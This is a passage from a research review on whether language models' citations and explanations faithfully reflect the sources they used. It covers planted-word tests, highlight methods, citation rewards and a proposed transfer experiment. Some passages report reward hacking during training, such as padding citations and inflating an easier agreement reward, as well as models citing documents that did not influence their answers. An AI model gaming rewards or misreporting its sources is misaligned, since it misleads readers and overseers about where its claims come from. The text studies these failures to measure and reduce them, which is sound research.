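The definition doesn't settle the case, because it leaves open what counts as causal influence. Wallat and colleagues suggest a testable condition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one in another way, such as from memory. But a model that first used document 1, then relied on memory once the document changed, would meet this condition and still answer "Berlin". So an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. To find out, a researcher would have to look at what happened inside the model.

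Changing the document to contradict the model's memory reveals more than removing the document. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses a swap like the one Song and colleagues applied to news articles. It takes a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, such as Berlin, and replaces it throughout the passages and their titles with a false one, such as Munich. The original claim counts as coming from the passages if the model now answers "Munich", and from memory if it still answers "Berlin". The procedure excludes cases where the value appears in the question and discards those where the model gives both values or neither.

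Replacing the value everywhere gives a clear result for many cases that removal can't decide, but it tests the model on a conflict that didn't exist when it wrote its answer. A model might answer "Berlin" from memory and use the passages only when they contradict what it learned in training. It might also rely on passages in general but reject one that names Munich as the capital, because the claim is obviously false. Replacing the value everywhere also can't show which passage the model used. If documents 1 and 3 both name Berlin and the model cites document 1, a change in its answer to "Munich" shows only that it followed at least one of them.

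Readers care whether the answer would have changed if the documents had been different, and the procedure still tests this. If it would have, they can trust the system to report an unusual contract or a recent change in the law. They care much less whether memory also contributed to the answer about Berlin. On this view, a citation can be good evidence that the model relies on the documents even if it would have given the same answer without them.

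### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested a different consequence of their definition, that irrelevant additions to the documents shouldn't change a citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write answers with references, and questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

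1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents, with citations.
2. The researchers take a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They add those words to a document that the model did not cite for the statement.
4. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered document for the same statement.

A document that merely contains the words "Emperor penguin" at the end is not evidence of which penguin is tallest. If the model cites it anyway, the researchers infer that the model is matching words between its answer and the documents, as they would expect from post-rationalisation.

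The result depended heavily on which document they put the words in. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 55% when the answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These percentages cover only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

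The claim that up to 57% of the model's citations are post-rationalised comes from a narrower measurement. In the most favourable of the three settings, the model cited 57% of the deliberately misleading documents. This doesn't show that 57% of its citations to unaltered documents were unfaithful.

The test is also only indirect evidence of post-rationalisation, because it reveals more about how a model chooses citations than about where its answers come from. A model could recall every answer from memory and then cite the document whose meaning best supports it. Planted words would rarely affect its choice, although all its citations would be post-rationalised. Another model could take its answers from the right document and be misled by planted words only when choosing what to cite. It would do badly on the test, although the documents had influenced its answers.

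### A missing control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. Some altered documents might attract a citation even without the planted words, so they subtract that share:

*attributable rate = share of altered documents cited with the planted words − share cited without them*

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, and instructed it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The planted text was four consecutive words from the model's own sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still there.

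The control, which omitted the planted words, was informative for only one type of document. When the researchers planted words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate had to be zero, because removing the words restored the original input and the model, set to always choose its most likely next token, repeated its original answer. When they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate, and models cited that passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

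The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages for being cited, so without the planted words the model cited them somewhere in the answer 100% of the time. Planting the words reduced that rate to between 79% and 90%, which would have looked like widespread post-rationalisation without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

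This gives no reason to doubt Wallat and colleagues' 57%, because that figure came from documents the model had previously left uncited. But the rates in the new study were much lower. For retrieved but uncited passages, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The researchers describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one citation in seven, but pooling their counts gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

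Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from how the two studies counted cases. Khan and Bhuyan included every case, whereas Wallat and colleagues included only those in which the original words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan note that the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so their return isn't a sign that the planting worked. If Wallat and colleagues' model never cited the altered document in the cases they left out, its rate over all cases would be between 36% and 40%. The rest may reflect the different models or the rule of one citation per sentence, which forces a model to drop the right citation to add a wrong one.

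### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan compared the original Qwen model with three search agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model cited the passage with the planted words.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
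|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did detectably better than the original model on any dataset. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search also had higher rates on the other three datasets. When the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer, its disadvantage was not significant on any dataset.

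The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a drop that large would halve the original model's rate, so the study could have missed an improvement of two or three points. The 7-point figure doesn't apply to improvements on RAGTruth, where the original rate was only 2.9% and couldn't fall that far. But the confidence intervals are narrower on that dataset, and they exclude an improvement of more than 0.7 points by any agent.

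The agents normally run several searches and choose their own queries, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison. The results therefore also may not apply to agents that search for themselves. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would usually have searched again. Khan and Bhuyan could test each model only on the questions it answered, so the models' rates come from partly different questions. The study included no model trained on similar data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

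A more basic objection is that a model that cites the altered passage could be following instructions. The planted words are in that passage, and the models were prompted to answer using only the numbered passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

The objection has some force in their own example. The plot summary mentioned the Joker shortly before the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the", and a generous reader could connect the two. But the objection doesn't explain why the model switched from citing an article that supported the whole answer to citing a fragment that supported half of it. The model chose the weaker evidence, but it is less clear whether this was post-rationalisation, because the article on Ledger may well have influenced the answer in both runs.

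### Highlights that miss the document

Attribution methods could in principle identify which document a model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether they do.

The researchers created questions whose answers show where the model got them. For example, one question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model would answer "Newport" from memory, but in the passage it reads, the headquarters are in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. In another version, the model reads one passage with Ankara and another with Calgary, so its answer also shows which passage it used.

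They tested four kinds of highlight on five models with up to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation replaces each token with a blank and measures the effect on the answer's score. Integrated gradients and attention work much as they do in the methods for explanations. The fourth, MechLight, was new and works in three steps:

1. For each attention head in the model, calculate how much it directly raises the score of each candidate answer.
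2. Choose the head that most favours the answer the model gave over its competitor: *head's score = contribution to "Ankara" − contribution to "Newport"*.
3. Highlight the input tokens to which this head paid most attention when the model began its answer.

The researchers then measured how well the scores of the five strongest highlights predicted whether the model had used the contradictory passage or its memory. Feature ablation scores removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight scores about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention scores about 9% each. In predicting which of two passages the model had used, MechLight removed about 25% of the uncertainty and feature ablation about 18%, while the other two methods again left most of it.

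Integrated gradients was quite good at the related task of locating an answer word that the model had copied from the passage, typically ranking it among the top few tokens. So it could often find "Ankara" without reliably showing whether the model had relied on the passage as a whole. Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention did so badly, because both score well on the usual tests that remove or keep highlighted words.

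All four methods also favoured passages in certain positions when the texts were long. Attention and MechLight tended to favour the first passage, and feature ablation and integrated gradients the second. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. It might reflect how the models process text or an error in the highlights, and the study can't distinguish the two.

MechLight's lead needs qualifying because it uses information that the other methods lack. It receives both candidate answers and chooses its head according to which one the model gave. A system in ordinary use would first have to work out what the model would have answered from memory. Even with this help, MechLight removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used.

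These results suggest that the methods for explanations may not transfer well to citations. G-TEx and CLUE choose their highlights by attention, and the best versions of Wang and Atanasova's feedback used attention or integrated gradients. A citation version of that feedback could tell a model which passage most influenced its answer and ask it to revise its references. If the highlights pointed to the wrong passage, the revision would replace one unfaithful citation with another. The same highlights may work better for explanations, where they only have to pick out important words from a sentence or two.

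The study also can't show how highlights perform when the document agrees with the model's memory. Sun and colleagues used only passages that contradict the model's memory, because only then could they be sure of the answer's source. They note that no comparable standard exists for supportive passages, which are presumably what most retrieval systems are supposed to provide.

### Rewarding citations by removing text

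An unfaithful citation has two possible remedies. The developer can make the model cite whatever influenced its answer, or make the answer depend more on the document it cites. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, chose the first. Their model writes a statement and then lists the sentences in the source that it relied on. They score each list by how the probability of the statement changes when the model reads different parts of the source:

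*necessity = log P(statement given the full source) − log P(statement given the source without the cited sentences)*

*sufficiency = log P(statement given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement given the full source)*

These are close relatives of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures for highlights, although here a higher sufficiency score is better. Adding them cancels the terms for the full source:

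*reward = log P(statement given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement given the source without them)*

Suppose a model states that a patient last had a seizure in March and cites a sentence from the clinic's letter. It gives the statement a probability of 0.80 when it reads only that sentence and 0.10 when it reads everything else, so the reward is log(0.80 ÷ 0.10), or about 2.1. For the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85, because the model already knows the answer, and the reward would be only 0.06. A model that cited nothing would get about −0.06. So when the model can answer from memory, the reward is nearly the same whether it cites the right sentence, the wrong one or none.

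Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. They had the model generate ten lists of citations for each statement and kept the list with the highest reward. They also trained the model on pairs of responses to prefer the better citations. The responses in each pair had the same statements and differed only in their citations, so the training gave no direct incentive to base the answers more closely on the documents.

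The researchers also had to stop the model from exploiting the reward. The lists with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer, so training directly on them taught the model to cite more text. The average citation across all the test questions grew from about 84 tokens to 153, and citation quality fell on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. Explanations that copy the input pose a similar problem. The researchers solved the length problem by adding random nearby sentences to the worse citation in each pair until both were equally long, so that length no longer distinguished the better one.

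They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to cite, and measured citation quality with F1, a score that combines GPT-4o's judgements of how fully the cited sentences support each statement and whether each cited sentence is relevant. Across five tasks, choosing the best of ten lists raised F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. On one task, summarising US government reports, F1 rose from 84.5 to 89.2. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

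SelfCite is the clearest example here of a transferred method. Researchers had judged highlights by removing text, and Chuang and colleagues turned this method into a reward for citations. They rightly say that a citation should reference the source the model used, but to evaluate the citations, GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences support the statement. The published gains are therefore in citation correctness and don't measure how often the trained model cites what influenced it.

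The improvement in correctness is still informative, because the reward didn't use GPT-4o's judgements. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the existing training data with citations that ContextCite had generated by removing parts of the source. F1 was 65.7 after this training, and rose to 71.5 after training with the reward and choosing the best of ten citation lists. So the passages that influence a statement are often the ones that support it, at least for long documents that the model can't know from memory. The agreement is only partial, though. ContextCite estimates influence more directly than a model trained to write citations, but it scored 68.9 on the same tasks with 256 runs per statement.

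### Rewarding agreement between the steps

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a search agent with a method called VERITAS. The agent alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results, and then answers. VERITAS checks whether its reasoning agrees with the text it has just retrieved, and whether its answer appears in its last piece of reasoning. The version with both checks used this reward:

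*reward = correct answer + 0.05 × reasoning agrees with retrieved text + 0.02 × answer appears in reasoning*

A correct answer earns 1 point. To score agreement with the retrieved text, the researchers trained a language model to imitate the judgements of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its judgements matched Claude's on about 90% of examples. The last term is scored by a simple search for the answer's words.

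Xu and colleagues trained a version of Search-R1 this way and tested it on seven sets of questions. With only the first check added to the reward for correct answers, the average score for agreement between retrieved text and reasoning rose from 0.608 to 0.697. The share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 0.808 to 0.869, although the reward didn't include that check, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Introducing the check from the start of training raised agreement to 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpret this as a form of reward hacking, in which training increases the easier reward at the expense of the main task. They therefore rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the data.

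The evidence for the improvement in agreement is weaker than the evidence for the improvement in accuracy, because the same model supplied the reward during training and scored agreement afterward. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 91% of 100 examples, but those examples came from before this training. An agent can learn to get higher scores without improving agreement, and a check on earlier examples wouldn't detect that.

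VERITAS also measures a different kind of faithfulness from the one that matters for citations. Both checks compare pieces of text, and neither changes the documents to see whether the answer changes. An agent could recall that Berlin is the capital, retrieve a page that confirms it, write a sentence of reasoning based on the page, and answer "Berlin". It would earn the full reward even if the page had made no difference. The agent also doesn't attach references to its answers. I would therefore not count VERITAS as a transfer of the methods for explanations, because it is closer to training a summariser to agree with its source.

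Khan and Bhuyan distinguish their study from VERITAS in a similar way. They point out that an agent can describe its search honestly but cite the wrong passage for the result, or reason badly but cite the right one.

### Penalising citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their own test to the reward. During training, the system would take an answer, insert some of the answer's words into a passage the model had not cited, and have the model answer again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model would lose some of its reward. The check requires only one more answer and a search for the citation, so it doesn't need a judge model.

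This would transfer a training method as well as a test, because it resembles rewarding an explanation for mentioning only the edits that changed the model's decision. But nobody has reported trying it. In the experiments so far, the planted words always came at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray fragments there. Varying the position of the planted words would make that harder.

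A model could also avoid the penalty by choosing citations by meaning instead of by matching words. This would help readers, because the citations would more often lead to a passage that supports the answer. But the model could still recall the answer first and look for the passage afterwards.

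## What evidence would show that the methods transfer

If a model trained with Khan and Bhuyan's proposed penalty stopped following planted words, that wouldn't show that it now cites the documents it uses. It also wouldn't show whether training on explanations would have had the same effect.

### Evidence for each kind of transfer

A test transfers if it gives correct results on the new kind of text. To check this, researchers need cited answers whose true source they already know, some with faithful citations and some with unfaithful ones. If the test does no better than guessing at telling them apart, it hasn't transferred, even if its design is sensible. The planted-words test needs this check because a model can fail it even when its answers come from the right document.

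A method transfers if adding it to a system improves the system's score on a measure of process faithfulness that the method did not optimise. SelfCite doesn't yet meet this standard, because its evaluation measured only whether the cited sentences supported the statements. A large study in which a method improved only the score it optimised would be evidence against transfer.

The trained behaviour transfers if a model trained only on explanations also cites more faithfully. If its explanations improve but its citations don't, that counts against transfer, provided that some other training can improve the citations. If no training can, the citation test may be too insensitive to detect an improvement.

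Results are mixed even for steps much smaller than the one from explanations to citations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, researchers rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an edit only when it had changed their decision. The correlation between mentions and influence rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on question sets not used in training. But when the models were trained on one kind of edit, randomly inserted words, and tested on another, remarks about the user's opinion, only one of them, Llama, showed any transfer. Neither model showed transfer in the opposite direction.

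The same researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their decision. The models' answers had a correlation of over 0.66 with the truth, but their explanations tended to leave out the edits they had correctly identified. A model might also be able to identify the document it used when asked directly but cite a different one in its answer, so researchers should test both its replies to direct questions and its citations.

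### An experiment with four arms

Transfer of the trained behaviour is the strongest claim, so it deserves the most careful experiment. Researchers could take one base model that already writes cited answers and compare four versions of it, called arms:

- The untrained arm is the base model as it stands.
- The faithfulness arm earns a reward when its explanations mention an edit that changed its answer or omit one that didn't. Its training contains no retrieved documents and no citations.
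- The practice arm gets the same questions, edits and number of training steps, but the system shuffles the rewards among explanations of similar length. Mentioning an influential word then earns no more than omitting it.
- The citation arm is trained directly on citations, for example with SelfCite's reward.

The practice arm shows how much of a gain would come from any extra training. Khan and Bhuyan's study had no such arm, and they say the most valuable addition a later study could make is one trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi and colleagues included a control model trained on the correct labels. But that model did not practise writing explanations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of faithful examples.

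The models in all four arms would then explain answers, cite documents and summarise articles. To test the citations, researchers could use planted words and documents that contradict each other. To test the summaries, they could swap a name throughout an article and record whether the summary contains the new name, the old one or neither.

For explanations, they need a measure that the training did not optimise. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a good candidate, which they call normalized simulatability gain. It is simulatability on a similar question, with another model as the predictor, measured as a share of the possible improvement:

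*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The similar questions come from real data and might, for example, describe two heart patients who differ only in age. Listing every adjective in the question wouldn't help anyone predict the effect of age.

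The choice of measure matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same explanations differently. It breaks each measure into the comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one, and how it combines the results. Simulatability gain differs from the training reward in both its comparisons and its assessments, so a rise in both would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

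### What each result would mean

The main comparison is between the faithfulness arm and the practice arm.

| Explanations | Citations | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness arm beats practice arm | Faithfulness arm beats practice arm | The trained behaviour transfers |
| Faithfulness arm beats practice arm | Only the citation arm improves | The training taught something specific to explanations |
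| Faithfulness arm beats practice arm | Faithfulness and practice arms improve equally | Extra training improves citations, with or without the faithfulness signal |
| Faithfulness arm beats practice arm | No arm improves | The citation test is insensitive or the citation training failed, so the question stays open |
| Faithfulness arm improves only on the test used in training | Any result | The training fitted the test, so the experiment reveals little about the transfer of faithfulness |

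Transfer could also be partial. Suppose the untrained and practice arms follow planted words 14% of the time, the citation arm 7% and the faithfulness arm 11%. Training on explanations would then have lowered the rate by three percentage points, compared with seven for training on citations. A developer who cared about citations would still train on them directly, but the result would suggest that the two skills have something in common.

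If citations improve, the model may be reporting its sources better or relying more on the documents. The summaries help distinguish these explanations, because better reporting alone shouldn't make summaries follow swapped names more often. If the faithfulness arm's summaries do follow them more often, its training probably made the model rely more on whatever it reads, which may also be why its citations improved.

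Researchers should also check whether training in the faithfulness arm made the model's explanations more specific to its own behaviour or just better in general. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain themselves can describe their own behaviour more closely than the behaviour in their training examples, although the training never corrects them for the difference. Swapping explanations between arms that gave the same answer would show whether each arm's explanations fit its own behaviour best.

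### Controls

An unedited baseline prevents researchers from mistaking a model's ordinary habits for post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan recommend showing that the baseline is zero rather than assuming it. When they had only added words to a document, they checked that removing those words restored the original input in all 10,720 cases. Summaries need a baseline too, because a summary that omits the swapped-in name might also have omitted the original name.

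Matching length prevents researchers from mistaking longer text for more faithful text. The practice arm partly controls for length, because shuffling rewards among explanations of similar length preserves any advantage that length brings. Researchers should also limit each statement to the same number of citations, because an answer that cites four of its five documents will usually include the right one. Two further checks, proposed with the mention-based reward, are whether explanations that mention an edit differ in length from those that don't, and how much of their wording comes from the question.

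Changes in accuracy can also look like changes in faithfulness. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy after training on explanations, but their larger model's accuracy on news headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after training in one of the three styles. A model that has become worse at a task may also be less confident in its answers, so blanking out one word changes them more easily. Its explanations would then pass the test more often without being more faithful. Researchers should therefore report faithfulness separately for right and wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automatic measures fail to detect unfaithful reasoning where models are wrong, which is another reason to separate them.

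A model can also seem more faithful because it declines difficult questions. Khan and Bhuyan found that their models declined between 15% and 52% of questions. They also dropped every answer that broke their citation format, which affected some models more than others. Future studies could compare the four arms only on questions that all of them answered, although these may be the easier ones. They should also report how many questions each arm answered, to show whether an arm scored higher by answering fewer.

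Finally, people who don't know which arm produced a text should rate its plausibility. Simulatability gain depends on another model reading the explanation, so clearer writing might raise the score even if the explanation contained no more information about the model being explained. If the faithfulness arm's gain appeared only in texts that raters found clearer, style would be a likely cause. The ratings would also show whether more faithful text was less convincing to readers.

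### How many claims the experiment needs

A claim here is a statement with a citation. The usual approximation for comparing two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, is:

*claims per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The number 7.85 comes from setting power at 80% and the significance level at 5%. With these settings, the experiment would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five, and would report a difference one time in 20 if there were none.

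Detecting a fall from 14%, the untrained model's rate on Natural Questions, to 7% would take about 300 claims in each arm (7.85 × 0.1855 ÷ 0.0049). Detecting a fall from 14% to 11% would take about 1,900 in each arm (7.85 × 0.2183 ÷ 0.0009). If an experiment with 300 claims per arm found no difference, that would be good evidence against a halving, but the experiment could easily miss partial transfer of the kind described above.

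These figures assume that the claims are independent. Claims from the same question share documents and an answer, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The required number should be multiplied by:

*1 + (claims per question − 1) × correlation between claims from the same question*

On RAGTruth, the untrained model produced 874 claims from 291 usable answers, or about three per answer. If the correlation between claims from the same answer were 0.3, the required sample would be 1.6 times as large, or about 480 claims per arm for the larger effect and 3,050 for the smaller one. RAGTruth would also be a poor choice because the untrained model followed planted words there only 2.9% of the time, so detecting even a halving would take about 1,600 independent claims.

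Using one claim from each question makes the claims closer to independent, but it requires many questions. In Khan and Bhuyan's case with the fewest usable answers, Search-R1 on QAMPARI, 500 questions produced 186. At that rate, 300 claims would take about 800 questions, and 1,900 would take about 5,100. Giving every arm the same questions could reduce the number needed if the arms tend to fail on the same ones.

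Each arm needs several training runs, because two runs with the same data can produce different models. Testing a single run per arm on more questions can't compensate for this. The researchers should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with four arms and several measures, some difference is likely to look significant by chance.

### Cases in which the source is known

Even a well-controlled experiment can show that a method transfers only if its measures detect faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that human judgement can't supply the ground truth and that existing tests measure only self-consistency. Researchers can respond by constructing cases in which they already know where the answer came from.

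One approach is to test the model on invented facts. If a document names the mayor of a made-up town and the model gives her name correctly, the name must have come from the input, because it was not in the training data. Putting the fact in only one document shows which document the model used. The experiment also needs questions that the model can answer from its training data but that none of the documents answers. If the model answers one of these, the answer came from its training, and any citation to the documents is unfaithful. A model that always cited the best-matching document would do badly on these questions, even if it did well on the invented facts.

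Another approach is to give the model conflicting documents, as Sun and colleagues did when they tested MechLight, and check whether it cites the one its answer agrees with. This tests citations more directly than planted words do, as long as neither document matches the answer the model would give without them.

Researchers can also train a model to make choices by a known rule. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices governed by random weights. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), each choice depended on five attributes with weights between −100 and 100, and the models saw 5,000 example choices but never the weights. For a choice between two flats, for instance, a model might have learned to give ceiling height a large positive weight and balconies a negative one. Common sense wouldn't reveal these preferences, and models without the training could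 not guess the weights.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o how heavily it had weighted each attribute, its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised this to 0.74. The correlation also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71, for preferences that the researchers had not instilled. This is one of the most encouraging results on transfer, although the model gave the same kind of report in both tasks. A version for citations could train a model to choose between sources using random weights for date, length and publisher, and then test whether it reports those weights accurately.

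Such experiments have to compare the report with what the model does, not with what the researchers intended. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) first estimates the weights implied by the model's choices. It then correlates them with the intended weights to test whether the training worked, and with the reported weights to test whether the report is faithful. If the researchers tried to instil a weight of 80 for ceiling height but the model's choices imply a weight of 40, an accurate report would give 40.

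### Checking the tests themselves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases to evaluate tests of whether explanations are faithful. They made one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and random scores would do so half the time.

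The study evaluated seven tests on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No test beat 50% for every model and task. Rewording the chain of thought was the most reliable test, and it did significantly better than chance in five of the eight combinations of model and task. No test did significantly better than chance on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

The counterfactual test with inserted words scored 0% throughout, but this doesn't show that the test rates unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. It gives each explanation only a pass or fail, so two explanations will often tie, and the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava found that graded versions of the tests that alter a chain of thought consistently did better than pass-or-fail versions, which supports using graded scores.

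The constructed cases can also be faulty. The researchers measured how predictable each of the two explanations was to each model, since the explanation that matches an edit should be more predictable to a model that has absorbed it. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. If the models had not absorbed the edits, CC-SHAP's scores on the analogy task for explanations written after the answer, 90% with one model and 35% with the other, don't mean much.

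In the main experiments, the edits were facts added to the prompt, not changes to the model's parameters. The design is therefore easy to adapt to cited answers, where retrieved documents also supply facts through the prompt. Researchers could use the design to check the planted-words test before relying on that test in the four-arm experiment. Sun's thesis also cites Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva's 2026 evaluation of faithfulness measures against ground truth.

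### From constructed cases to ordinary ones

Sun's thesis warns that a test that works on constructed cases may fail on ordinary ones. A model might handle two documents that openly contradict each other differently from two that agree. Results from models with instilled preferences may also fail to transfer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that fine-tuning may have given GPT-4o a stored description of its preferences, which it could recall without observing how it makes a decision. A model is unlikely to have a stored description of why it just cited a particular document.

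The objection limits what success on constructed cases can show, because ordinary cases may be harder, but failure is still informative. If a test can't identify the source of an invented fact when only one document contains it, researchers have little reason to trust it when three documents agree.

Researchers could narrow the gap by running all four arms on both kinds of case. If the faithfulness arm beat the practice arm on invented facts, conflicting documents and ordinary questions with planted words, the gain would be unlikely to come from a single peculiarity of the constructed cases. If it beat the practice arm only on constructed cases, the gain might depend on the model detecting that something was odd. Researchers could also make the conflicts gradually less obvious, from two different capitals to two slightly different dates, and see whether the advantage persists.

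### Larger and newer models

Most of the transfer results come from small open models, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Hase and Potts trained much larger models, but they tested transfer to new cues and questions, not to citations. None of these studies trained a leading commercial model from 2026.

Mayne and colleagues come closest to covering current systems. They evaluated 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The explanations helped predictors in every case, with gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations from the smallest models were the most likely to mislead all five predictors, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Mayne and colleagues did not train the models or test citations, so their results can't show whether faithfulness transfers. The results do show that explanations from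 models at this level could still be much better.

They also warn that many older tests depend on tricking a model or catching it in an error, and will detect less as models improve. Planted words may have this problem. If a stronger model followed them only 1% of the time, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 4,700 independent claims per arm, and a low rate still wouldn't prove that the model's citations were faithful. Conflicting documents and simulatability gain should remain useful for longer, because neither requires the model to make an obvious mistake. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers could apply them to commercial models whose parameters they can't access.
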